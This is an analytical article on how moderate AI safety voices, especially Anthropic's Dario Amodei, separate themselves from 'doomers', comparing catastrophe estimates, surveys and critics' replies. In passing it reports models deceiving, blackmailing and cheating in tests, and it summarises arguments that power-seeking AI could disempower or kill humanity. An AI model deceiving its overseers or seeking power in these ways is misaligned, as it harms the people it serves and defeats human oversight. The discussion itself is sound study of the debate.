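# How moderate AI safety figures distance themselves from high catastrophe estimates, and what it gains or costs them

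## Catastrophe estimates, "doomers" and the radical flank effect

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Most people in the field think the worst outcomes deserve attention, but their estimates of how likely those outcomes are sometimes differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two American researchers and writers, hold that AI development on its present course will almost certainly kill everyone. High-estimate advocates are people who, like them, publicly call a catastrophe likely or near certain. Moderates also take catastrophic risk seriously, but they publicly distance themselves from that view. They may give a lower estimate or none at all, emphasize what the technology could do for medicine or economic growth, or make smaller demands of governments.

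The two camps often back the same safeguards, such as published safety frameworks, incident reports, outside audits, evaluators inside companies and limits on the pace of development. So they disagree partly about AI and partly about how to persuade people. Many moderates expect people to listen more if they don't sound like Yudkowsky. Some critics reply that each disavowal gives the public a reason to relax.

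"Doomer" is a mostly hostile label for people who warn of AI catastrophe. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites it and "accelerationist" as examples of name-calling in a debate that has begun to turn tribal. The label has no set probability threshold, so an investor may call a researcher who puts the risk at 10% a doomer, while Yudkowsky may consider the same researcher an optimist.

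### What a p(doom) measures

A person's p(doom), short for "probability of doom", is the probability they assign to AI causing a catastrophe. It expresses a degree of belief, since nobody can calculate it from past cases the way an insurer calculates the chance of a house fire. People also differ on what they count as doom. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes two levels of risk that people conflate in everyday talk. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but leaves room for recovery. An existential risk ends humanity or permanently cuts off its prospects, including in futures where people survive under a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove.

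Catastrophe estimates can differ in outcome and time frame as well as in probability. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads research at the AI company Anthropic on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, put the chance that AI kills all humans "within the next decade" above 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports, without a time frame, that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, has estimated a 10–20% chance of extinction. It also repeats the 25% chance that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave of things going "really, really badly". Amodei's number is the highest, but its outcome is the vaguest, and a person could hold it and still think extinction very unlikely. Hubinger's estimate starts at the same 10% as Hinton's but is arguably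 the most alarming of the three, because it concerns the death of everyone within a decade.

Two people who both put the risk at 10% can disagree widely if they have different deadlines in mind. Suppose the yearly risst stayed constant, which few people believe but which makes the comparison simple. A 10% risk over ten years would then mean a risk of about 65% over a century, because the chance of surviving ten such decades is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 0.35. A 10% risk over a century would mean about 1% in the first decade.

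The same thing happens within a single group of forecasters. The newest expert figures are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from a survey of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with strong records in forecasting contests) between May 19 and June 10, 2026. The median expert gave a 62% probability that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. The institute also asked about a far larger catastrophe, in which AI causes the deaths of over a tenth of humanity within five years. For that, the median expert's answer depended on how fast AI advances before 2030:

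| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant to human workers | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A journalist could truthfully report this panel's estimate of serious AI harm as 62%, as 10% or as less than one in a thousand.

Besides progress scenarios, many public statements include another kind of condition that listeners miss. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined that company's board in September 2026, wrote that if developers build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) without more robust alignment, he expects humanity to lose control of it permanently. "If that happens then most people could die," he added, as Axios reported. Yudkowsky and Soares include a very similar condition in their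 own claim. Someone who sees a 90% chance of catastrophe if superintelligence is built unsafely, and a 20% chance that anyone builds it that way, gets an 18% chance of catastrophe from that route. Two people can therefore agree almost entirely about the technology and still give very different numbers, because one of them trusts companies and governments to stop in time.

Listeners also interpret these estimates in different ways. Axios notes that inside a lab, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while almost nobody would accept a 10% risk from a plane or a drug. This is awkward for moderates, because a figure that sounds restrained to colleagues, who compare it with Yudkowsky's near certainty, may sound very frightening to a legislator.

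### How far experts disagree

The largest survey of AI researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025), collected answers in 2023 from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) is mainly about how AI systems answer one of those questions, which concerned "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" and set no deadline. It also reports the answers of the 1,321 researchers who responded to that question. Their median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, with the middle 90% of answers running from 0% to 70%.

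At least one researcher in twenty answered zero, and about as many answered 70% or higher. Those high answers pull the mean (16%) to about three times the median (5%). An advocate who wants a mainstream number can accurately cite either figure, though neither is a view that most researchers share.

More recent work uses milder thresholds for catastrophe, which makes its numbers look higher. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study with 272 experts in late 2025. Participants rated risks anonymously over three rounds and could revise their ratings after seeing their peers' ratings and reasons. If governments and companies carried on as they were, the panel gave 18 of 24 types of risk at least a 10% probability of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. The highest was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as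 deception and weapons design. Either more than a million deaths or a financial loss above $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute's larger catastrophe would kill some 800 million people. That difference probably accounts for most of the gap between 21.5% and the 1% or less that the institute's experts gave for the same deadline, though one figure is a mean and the other a median. Saeri and colleagues warn that their percentages summarise expert belief and that small changes to the thresholds could move individual risks across the 10% line.

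Definitions don't explain everything, however. In an earlier project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI to work through their reasons on one agreed question, the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group put it at 20% and the sceptical group at 0.12%, and that neither moved much toward the other. The two sides were far closer on whether AI would cause severe harm to humanity within the next thousand years, through a major fall in population, very low reported well-being, or extinction. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Much of their disagreement was about how soon AI would cause harm and about the very worst case.

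Field surveyed 111 AI experts to find the beliefs behind such gaps. He had them rate nine statements on a five-point scale and found that their answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a misbehaving system, and that talk of catastrophic risk is overstated. People who saw AI as an "uncontrollable agent" expected advanced systems to develop drives toward self-preservation and control, and wanted more caution. The second group also knew more of the safety literature. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on.

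Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research, but his data support this only weakly. The correlation between knowing that term and rejecting the view that risks are overstated was 0.23, and the causation may run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. When he gave participants a short text, either on AI risk or on an unrelated AI topic, their opinions barely changed. The sample is also limited, because only about one in ten of those he emailed replied, and the safety researchers, at most about ten people, came mostly from the fellowship that funded the study.

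In his survey, about 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both. A fair number of experts sincerely hold the moderate view that the risks are serious but the loudest voices exaggerate them, even if that view is also useful in public relations.

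### What Yudkowsky and Soares claim and want

Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California, and Soares is its president. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that if any company or country builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, every human being will die. Engineers make modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until the system performs well, rather than by writing its goals line by line, and in their view the resulting drives match the training target only loosely. They consider this mismatch a nuisance in a weak system, but they argue that a system far more capable than people would pursue its own odd goals with all the energy and matter it could reach, and that humanity would die as a side effect. People would then have no chance to learn from the failure and try again.

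They therefore want governments to agree by treaty to a worldwide halt to the development of more capable AI, with international monitoring of the advanced chips that training requires and restrictions on research that would make training cheaper. They also want governments to be willing to use force against a state that defies the ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) similarly argues that avoiding extinction would take coordination among all the relevant companies and governments. As evidence of expert concern, it cites the 20% that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio gave in 2023, the survey of AI researchers, an estimate of 10–25% from Amodei, and warnings by the heads of OpenAI and xAI. Advocates of a halt thus use moderates' estimates to support their argument, even though moderates may disown advocates with higher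 estimates.

### Boundary work

When moderates say they are not doomers, they are doing what sociologists call "boundary-work". Thomas Gieryn introduced the term in a 1983 article on how scientists mark off science from non-science. He didn't look for a criterion that separates the two, as philosophers had long done, but studied how scientists draw the line in lectures and pamphlets, and how this gains them authority, money and freedom from interference. His best-known example is John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist who campaigned for public support of science. Tyndall described science differently depending on the rival, and both descriptions were partly true. He presented it as useful, empirical and sceptical when the rival was the clergy, but as theoretical and devoted to knowledge for its own sake when the rivals were engineers and mechanics, who could claim to be more useful still.

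Another of Gieryn's cases sits closer to the AI dispute. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh the phrenologists, who read character from the shape of the skull, regarded themselves as scientists. The city's anatomists and philosophers refused them the title, and the leading phrenologist, George Combe, failed in his bid for the university's chair of logic. Tyndall's clergymen had never wanted to be scientists. Combe did. High-estimate advocates are in that position as well, since Yudkowsky was writing about the dangers of superintelligence long before most of today's moderates had jobs in the field. (The parallel is about who gets to speak for a field. It is no evidence that Yudkowsky is as wrong as Combe was.)

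In the context of AI, boundary work means what a group says and does to distinguish itself from another group and protect its credibility. The term does not imply bad faith. A policy researcher who puts the risk of extinction at 3% really does disagree with Soares, and would mislead people by pretending otherwise. But someone can disagree for years without announcing it at the start of every speech, and announcing it can have its own effects.

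### Radical flank effects

Herbert Haines, a sociologist who studied the American civil rights movement, explained in the 1980s how a movement's extreme wing can help or hurt its moderates. A positive radical flank effect is a gain in support for moderates caused by the more extreme wing. Radicals can make demands that once seemed bold look reasonable, or create a crisis that the authorities settle by dealing with someone milder. A negative radical flank effect is a loss of support for moderates, which happens when the public or the government doesn't distinguish them from the radicals, whose reputation then harms the whole movement. Both effects can occur at once among different audiences. Haines judged the balance largely by how much money outsiders gave to moderate civil rights organisations.

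Most of the research on radical flanks concerns extreme tactics. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth and the sociologist Kurt Schock, for instance, examined what happens to mass nonviolent campaigns when an armed struggle runs alongside them. But a wing can also be extreme in its demands, or in its beliefs and the words it uses for them, and it can easily be extreme in one of these ways without the others. A group could blockade a data centre to win only a rule on incident reports. Hubinger states a risk of extinction that most people would find shocking, and works for a company that builds frontier AI. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence, a drastic demand that he is pursuing through ordinary legislation.

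Yudkowsky and Soares hold extreme beliefs and make extreme demands, but they use conventional tactics such as writing books, giving interviews and talking to officials. Findings about riots or armed wings therefore only partly apply to them, since the reasons audiences recoil from violence may not extend to an alarming book. The contrast mechanism could still work, because a treaty to halt AI worldwide makes an audit requirement look small. But it might make moderates' demands seem more reasonable without doing the same for their beliefs, if listeners come to see audits as modest and the danger they address as fantasy.

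Haines's definitions concern the presence of an extreme wing and leave open what moderates should say about it. A moderate can benefit from Yudkowsky's existence without ever mentioning him, so a positive flank effect would not show that disowning him helps. To separate the two effects, let S(wing, disown) be the share of an audience that supports a given safeguard, where each variable is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The flank effect is S(1,0) − S(0,0), the change in support when the wing appears and the moderates say nothing about it. The effect of distancing is S(1,1) − S(1,0), the change in support when moderates disown a wing that is already present.

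The effect of an extreme wing's presence is easily confused with the effect of disowning it. Suppose 50% of an audience supports outside audits when it has heard of no extreme wing, 56% when it knows of one that moderates ignore, and 53% when moderates disown it. A moderate who compares 53% with 50% will conclude that distancing works, but the wing's presence added six points and the disavowal removed three. With other figures, the wing could have reduced support and the disavowal restored it.

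To settle the question, a study would therefore have to compare support for safeguards when moderates distance themselves from advocates with high catastrophe estimates and when the same moderates ask for the same safeguards without doing so. The rest of the message would have to stay the same, which is hard to arrange outside an experiment because speakers who disown "doomers" usually also state a lower risk and praise the technology. The study would also have to measure support for the safeguards rather than approval of the speaker, since an audience may well like a speaker more for sounding calm and then see less need for the safeguards.

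## How AI company leaders separate themselves from "doomers"

Dario Amodei has tried harder than any other AI company leader to explain that he isn't a doomer. He led the work on the language model GPT-3 at OpenAI, left to co-found Anthropic, and now runs one of the companies closest to building the kind of AI he warns about. Some investors and rival executives find his warnings far too gloomy, while people who expect a catastrophe complain that he misrepresents them.

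AI executives use some mix of four moves to separate themselves from advocates with high catastrophe estimates. They state a probability of catastrophe well short of Yudkowsky's near certainty, or decline to state one. They deny that doom is inevitable. They criticise the tone of people who are more worried than they are. They ask for limited remedies, such as disclosure rules, instead of a worldwide halt. High-estimate advocates can argue with an executive who says catastrophe isn't inevitable, but an executive who calls their warnings quasi-religious is advising the audience not to listen to them.

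### Amodei's objection to the label

In July 2025 the journalist Alex Kantrowitz interviewed Amodei for the *Big Technology* podcast. Amodei had recently warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, and he had annoyed Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, by asking the US government for export controls. He told Kantrowitz, "I get very angry when people call me a doomer" (transcript, The Singju Post, 2025). He explained that his father had died in 2006 of an illness with a cure rate of about 50%, and that within three or four years researchers had raised that rate to roughly 95%. Amodei said this had taught him how much harm a delay can do, and that the people who cheer for acceleration online don't seem to care about the benefits at all.

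Later in the interview he said, "I'm not, but there are doomers out there," meaning people who claim to know that nobody can build this technology safely. He had looked at their arguments and considered them "gobbledygook". He found it reasonable to think AI might endanger humanity as a whole, but he called the idea of a logical proof that nobody could make it safe "nonsense" and the position "intellectually and morally unserious". He then said the same of people with trillions of dollars at stake who wanted no regulation for ten years.

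Amodei also objected to thinking about the risk as a single gamble. He said some people hear that a developer sees a 5 or 10% chance of disaster and conclude that the developer is rolling dice. He described development as "a multi-step game" in which a company builds a somewhat more powerful model, tests it more intensively, and decides what to do next. He has a point, because any p(doom) depends partly on whether developers will stop in time, but his argument depends on their willingness to do so. Amodei said that if models became a few years more advanced with only the alignment techniques of 2025, he would "definitely be advocating for us to slow down a lot". He didn't say who would judge whether the techniques had improved enough.

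### A quarter is not a small number

Two months later, at a conference in Washington, an interviewer asked Amodei for his p(doom). Axios' *Amodei on AI* reports that he replied, "I really hate that term," and then gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" and a 75% chance of things going "really, really well". Taken literally, those figures leave no probability for a mixed outcome, so he was probably dividing the possibilities roughly in two.

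A 25% estimate is high even for such a vague outcome. It is above the range Hinton has given for extinction, and five times the 5% median among the AI researchers who answered the survey question on extinction or permanent disempowerment. Two people on the other side give higher estimates. In *What Dario Amodei Misses In "The Adolescence of Technology"*, an episode of his interview show *Doom Debates*, Liron Shapira puts his own p(doom) at about 50%. His guest Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), settles on 75% when Shapira presses him for one number.

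The estimates are easier to compare as odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The median researcher's 5% is odds of 1 to 19, Amodei's 25% is 1 to 3, Shapira's 50% is even, and Stewart's 75% is 3 to 1. Amodei's odds are about six times the median researcher's, while Shapira's are three times Amodei's. The comparison is rough because these people have different outcomes in mind, but by this measure Amodei, who gets angry at the word "doomer", is closer to Shapira, the host of *Doom Debates*, than to the median researcher in his own field.

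Amodei's 25% estimate does little to separate him from advocates with high estimates. Many listeners would count him among them if they heard only that number. He distances himself mainly by what he says about inevitability, tone and remedies, and did so most fully in January 2026.

### "Avoid doomerism"

That month, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei described the dangers of "powerful AI", a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and able to run as millions of fast copies. He thought it might be one or two years away. Before describing any danger, he gave three rules for talking about risk: avoid doomerism, acknowledge uncertainty, and "intervene as surgically as possible".

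He defines doomerism partly as the belief that doom is inevitable, which he considers "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". He also uses the word more broadly for thinking about AI risk "in a quasi-religious way". He says some of the least sensible people, whom he doesn't name, became the most prominent during 2023 and 2024, often through sensational social media accounts. In his account, they used language that reminded listeners of religion or science fiction, demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it, and made a backlash certain.

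Amodei uses two footnotes to present his position as fair and consistent. In the first, he cites his warning in *Machines of Loving Grace*, his 2024 essay on the benefits of AI, against treating the technology as a prophecy of salvation, and says prophecies of doom are unhelpful for the same reasons. In the second, he writes that Anthropic "cautiously advocated" for a judicious, evidence-based approach when talk of AI risk was popular, and still does now that it is unpopular. This second claim is open to dispute. Critics remember SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety plans from developers of the largest models. Anthropic asked for changes, and after the bill was amended, Amodei told the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it. Anthropic's requests looked like resistance to critics who thought the original bill was already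 modest, though they also fit Amodei's description of caution.

He emphasizes uncertainty surprisingly strongly for someone who had given a 25% figure four months earlier. "Nothing here is intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood," he writes, adding that AI may not advance nearly as fast as he imagines. He also favors restrained remedies. He wants companies to act voluntarily and governments to pass simple rules that impose "the least burden necessary", starting with laws that make developers disclose what they find. He accepts that stronger action may eventually be justified, but only once there is better evidence of a specific, imminent danger.

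A halt is not among his options. He considers it "fundamentally untenable" to stop AI or even to slow it substantially, because the recipe is simple, other companies would follow it almost as fast, and authoritarian governments would carry on if democratic ones stopped. He would instead deny those governments advanced chips and chip-making equipment. That might give democracies a lead of a few years, some of which they could spend on building AI more carefully. (By September 2026 he was telling CBS News (2026) that the speed of progress was a "warning sign that we need to slow down".)

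Amodei disavows doomers in the essay, but a few paragraphs later he gives warnings that would get most other people called doomers. He asks readers to imagine 50 million geniuses appearing somewhere in the world around 2027, and writes that a competent security official might call this the most serious threat in a century. He says he is trying "to jolt people awake".

### His case against inevitable misalignment

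In the technical part of the essay, Amodei considers whether powerful AI would turn on people. He first rejects the view that training AI systems to do as people ask rules this out, because developers have already seen models deceive, blackmail and cheat during tests. He also compares training to growing something rather than building it.

As he then describes the pessimists' reasoning, a developer trains a model on many kinds of tasks, from writing apps to designing drugs, and gaining power helps with nearly all of them. The model therefore learns to seek power, either for its own sake or because it reasons that power will help with whatever task it is given. Once it is capable enough, it does the same in the real world and takes control, disempowering or killing humanity as a side effect.

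Amodei thinks this mistakes "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof. In his experience, clean stories about how AI will behave often turn out wrong, and people who don't build AI systems underestimate how often. He also thinks the argument tacitly assumes that a model must be "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal" and must choose every action by how well it serves that goal. To him, Anthropic's research suggests something messier. A model first picks up many humanlike characters, or "personas", from an enormous quantity of human writing. Later training seems mostly to select among these. It can also teach the model how to go about a task, so the model doesn't have to work out its own means from the goal alone.

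He then offers a weaker version of the pessimists' argument that does worry him. Models develop strange behaviours for many reasons. Some of these behaviours will be persistent and coherent, some will be destructive, and a very capable system that combined these traits could threaten everyone. A model might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, decide that humanity deserves to die for what it does to animals, or conclude that it is playing a video game in which the goal is to defeat all other players. It might also seek power because it has picked up a villain's personality. Amodei concludes that misalignment is a real risk but isn't "inevitable, or even probable, from first principles".

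People who quote the essay tend to leave out the words "or even probable", which make his claim considerably stronger. Much of the dispute about the essay is over whether he argued for the strong claim or only for the weak one.

### Whether the essay is fair to its targets

Zvi Mowshowitz wrote the fullest reply, *On The Adolescence of Technology*, in his AI newsletter. He liked much of Amodei's essay and said it slightly improved his opinion of Anthropic. But he thought Amodei was weakest when criticising people more worried than himself, and he called parts of Amodei's description of them "a clear strawman". Stewart took a similar view on Shapira's show, and also approved of the essay's broadest message, that the stakes are very high and things could end badly.

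Their simplest complaint is about the word "inevitable" in Amodei's definition. Stewart said that if he believed doom was inevitable, "I would just be relaxing." He puts the overall chance that superintelligence kills everyone at 60–90%, but the danger of building it with current techniques at more than 90%. Most of the hope in his lower figure comes from the possibility that nobody builds it. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is also conditional. Someone who accepts that claim has a reason to stop people from building it, so the belief is hardly self-fulfilling. Amodei's definition fits a fatalist who has given up, but the best-known advocates with high estimates spend their working lives asking governments to intervene.

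The critics are right about the opening passage. Their criticism is weaker where Amodei uses "inevitably" again in the technical part, because there he is describing what training does to a powerful system, and his description is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares believe about present methods. Stewart thinks disaster is more than 90% likely if someone builds superintelligence with those methods, while Amodei denies that misalignment is even probable on theoretical grounds. They disagree about this, and no misdescription is involved.

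Amodei's complaint about monomania is more technical. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, replied that the number of things an AI wants "bears zero relevance to anything". He and others used to describe a superintelligence that wanted only paperclips because one goal is easier to explain, and Amodei seems to have mistaken this teaching example for a premise of the argument. An AI that wants paperclips, staples and a hundred other objects can still use all the matter and energy it can get, and it has no more reason than one that wants only paperclips to leave any for people, unless their welfare is also one of its goals.

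Yudkowsky's reply deals with only half of the objection. Amodei also doubts that models choose actions by calculating which ones best serve a goal. A model trained to write software may correctly predict that taking over a data centre would help it finish the job, and still just write the software, because training gave it habits of work rather than an outcome to maximise. People often act from habit in this way too. Mowshowitz answers that an agent guided by rules or a sense of virtue would also find power useful, and that the psychological quirks of today's models come from their limitations and will disappear with them. This prediction is about systems that don't exist yet, so Anthropic's findings about current models can't refute it and Mowshowitz has no example to confirm it. The two sides still disagree about how much anyone can learn about future AI from today's models.

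Shapira and Stewart were angriest that Amodei didn't name the critics he meant. Stewart accused him of keeping "plausible deniability" by leaving them unnamed. Shapira said that Amodei had discussed these questions in depth with Yudkowsky and his colleagues as early as 2014, and so knew the best version of their argument. Amodei could fairly answer that there were plenty of silly social media accounts in 2023. But readers who have heard of only one or two people who predict doom will probably apply "quasi-religious" to them, and those people can't easily defend themselves against a description that may not refer to them.

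Stewart's most important objection concerns the burden of proof. Amodei spends much of his effort showing that the pessimists haven't proved their case. Stewart replies that they don't need to, because the question is whether the risk is high enough that humanity should change course, and someone can think it is without believing that disaster is inevitable. Amodei himself puts the chance of things going really, really badly at one in four, which makes this objection hard to dismiss. A government that believed the risk was that high would not normally wait for proof that disaster was inevitable.

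Amodei thinks a halt would fail because nobody could enforce it. If he is right, even a very high p(doom) wouldn't make a halt good policy. However, he states this more confidently than anything he says about misalignment, and the claim could be self-fulfilling, which is the charge he makes against doomers. When the head of a leading AI company says that no agreement with rival countries is possible, governments have less reason to try for one.

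### August 2026: the charge of gloom

By the summer of 2026, the more prominent complaint was that Amodei sounded too much like a doomer. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Says He's Not an AI Pessimist* (2026) reports that the investor Gavin Baker blamed Amodei's warnings for helping to turn people against AI. Baker said Amodei had "lost the argument" on regulation and ought to be "a more positive advocate for his own industry" as the future head of one of the world's most important companies.

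Amodei answered on August 15 in a long post on X, a site he seldom uses. He described his messages as "about equally balanced between risks and benefits" and pointed to his essays. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports that he blamed social media clips for making him seem gloomier than he is. He may be right about the essays, since *Machines of Loving Grace* is as hopeful as its successor is grim. But few people read either, and a warning about mass unemployment spreads further than a long discussion of neuroscience, so his audience may hear mostly about the risks.

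He agreed with Baker that the public dislikes AI but not about the cause. In the extract Willison (2026) reproduced, he called it "a crisis of trust" that goes back decades, in which people suspect companies and governments of finding new ways to cheat them. In his view, a cheerful advertising campaign wouldn't help because most people now hear the promise that AI will cure cancer as a cliché or a deception. "The thing that will work is actually curing cancer," he wrote. He thought the best criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they hadn't yet delivered what they promised.

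He again proposed moderate remedies. Fortune (2026) quotes him asking for "rules of the road" that would address specific risks and still leave room for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Ma adds that he wanted the rules to constrain the leading companies too, and that he favoured an organisation like FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under government supervision. He also supported the Trump administration's position on testing AI models.

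Unlike in the January essay, Amodei doesn't distance himself from anyone in the passages of the post that Ma, PYMNTS and Willison quote, although an executive accused of pessimism could easily name Yudkowsky as the real pessimist. He defends the practice of warning about risk, and says that honesty about it is "no worse than" silence for public trust and may be better. This is a little hard to reconcile with his view in January that alarming voices were partly responsible for a backlash. He could explain the difference by saying that politicians and the public react to different things, and a footnote in the essay contrasts a worried public with complacent policymakers.

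### What other company leaders say

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, handles the question differently. *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity* (Lichtenberg, 2025) quotes him telling the podcaster Theo Von in July 2025 that "no one knows what happens next". Fourteen months later, in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), he said that models were becoming superhuman in many ways and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters". He attaches no probability to either remark. If nobody knows what will happen, he doesn't need to argue that doom isn't inevitable.

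Altman also tends to change the danger he talks about. In October 2025, he was more worried that AI would sway people by accident than that it would take over on purpose, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) reports that in August 2026 he warned of a future in which a handful of companies or people control AI and everyone else loses their say. He proposes a larger remedy than Amodei does. Platformer's *Why the tech industry can't keep up with the AI backlash* describes an op-ed in which he repeated his call for an international body to govern AI safety. One of his arguments for it, that it would keep power from becoming too concentrated, doesn't require him to mention extinction.

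Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, refuses to give a p(doom). On Lex Fridman's podcast in July 2025, he said that a number would imply a precision nobody has, but that the risk was certainly above zero and probably not negligible. He recommended cautious optimism. During 2025 he also called for international research modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, and an inspection body like the one for nuclear energy. At Davos in January 2026 he went further and said he would probably support a pause if every other company and country joined it. That condition may never be met, but his position still differed from that of Amodei, who published his case against a halt that same month.

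In his November 2025 essay *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, proposed building very capable systems that serve people and have limited autonomy. This proposal treats loss of control as something developers can avoid by choosing what to build. The following month he said Microsoft would not continue developing a system that might escape its makers' control. He also endorsed some alarm rather than criticising it, telling the BBC that anyone who isn't a little afraid isn't paying attention.

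Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sat beside Amodei on the stage in Washington when Amodei gave his 25%. A month later, Clark published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, where he compares humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. When the child turns on the light, the shapes are usually clothes on a chair, but Clark thinks this time some of them are real creatures. He describes himself as both optimistic about the technology and deeply afraid, and he directs his criticism at people who insist AI is merely a tool. As a remedy, he proposes that people who worry about misaligned systems force companies to publish what they know about such systems.

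The table sets these statements beside Amodei's.

| Leader | Number | Inevitability | Tone of more worried people | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | 25%, when asked | Argues against it at length | "Gobbledygook", "quasi-religious" | Disclosure laws, chip export controls |
| Altman | None | Says nobody knows | No criticism | International safety body |
| Hassabis | Declines; above zero | Cautious optimism | Criticises the numbers, not the people | International research and inspection; a pause if all join |
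| Suleyman | None | Treats control as a design choice | Calls some fear sensible | Systems with limited autonomy |
| Clark | None | Hopeful but afraid | Defends fear | Compulsory disclosure |

All five leave room for a good outcome, and none asks for an unconditional halt. Only Amodei gives a number, and only he attacks the manner of people more worried than he is. Other chief executives sometimes acknowledge the risk while expressing optimism. Axios quotes Google's Sundar Pichai as saying he is "optimistic on the p(doom) scenarios" although "the underlying risk is actually pretty high". Elon Musk, who has put the risk as high as 20%, said in July 2025 that AI would most likely be good, and that if it wasn't, he would at least like to be alive to see it.

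### Why they might do it

The simplest explanation is that Amodei means what he says. He gave the same view of the pessimists' arguments in July 2025 and, in more detail, in January 2026. His doubts about predicting AI from first principles are what one might expect from someone who has spent a decade watching models surprise their makers. If he cared only about looking moderate, he would also have chosen a smaller number than 25%. But sincere disagreement explains his denial that catastrophe is inevitable much better than it explains "quasi-religious", since he could have made every technical point without that term. He gives a tactical reason for his tone, saying that discussion of risk has to be sober enough to survive changes in political fashion.

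Anthropic wants export controls and disclosure laws, so it needs officials who are willing to talk to it. In the essay, Amodei complains that even these seemingly sensible proposals have been rejected in Washington, and he says that Anthropic looks for points of agreement with the administration. That gives him a clear reason to avoid sounding like Yudkowsky, though it is less clear that officials reward him for it. *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a Republican senator accused him of an "alarmist approach" to AI.

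Recruitment is a less obvious motive. In the summer of 2025 Meta was offering AI researchers enormous sums to change employers, and Amodei told Kantrowitz that Anthropic had lost far fewer people than its rivals because its staff "truly believe in the mission". That mission only makes sense to employees who believe that the danger is serious and that they can reduce it. If AI were safe, there would be little reason to prefer a company founded on safety, and if nobody could make it safe, a conscientious researcher shouldn't help to build it at all. This doesn't show that Amodei tailors his views to hiring, and the evidence on retention is his own account. But he knows that a mission can attract recruits, because he told Kantrowitz that leaders at companies where he had worked before often used such a story to recruit people, and that he came to think it was insincere.

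The first explanation critics give is commercial. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026, and Ma notes that Amodei and Altman had each softened their warnings about jobs as the listings approached. Amodei had gone from predicting heavy losses of white-collar work to calling AI a multiplier of output. The timing fits this change on jobs, but it fits poorly with what he said about catastrophe. He was already denouncing doomers in July 2025, more than a year before the expected listing, and he called for a slowdown in September 2026, when the listing seemed only weeks away.

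The commercial explanation is also too flexible. Axios reports that when Anthropic's Evan Hubinger gave his estimate of extinction risk in September 2026, some observers took it for "a calculated dose of fear marketing" ahead of the listing. A year earlier, Nvidia had accused Amodei of lobbying for "regulatory capture" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*). If calm statements reassure investors and frightening ones advertise the product, a financial motive fits anything an executive might say, so it can't explain why Amodei says one thing rather than another.

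Altman also had a share sale coming and also needs friends in government, yet he doesn't attack doomers in any of the statements above. That may be partly because hardly anyone would mistake him for one. Amodei shares much of his vocabulary, many of his worries and part of his hiring pool with the people he disowns. Gieryn's scientists likewise worked hardest to distinguish themselves when a rival had a plausible claim to the same ground. Clark doesn't quite fit this explanation, since he works at the same company as Amodei, has the same investors and faces the same accusations, but chose to tell people that he was afraid.

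## Policy researchers and safety institutes: limited requests and no headline number

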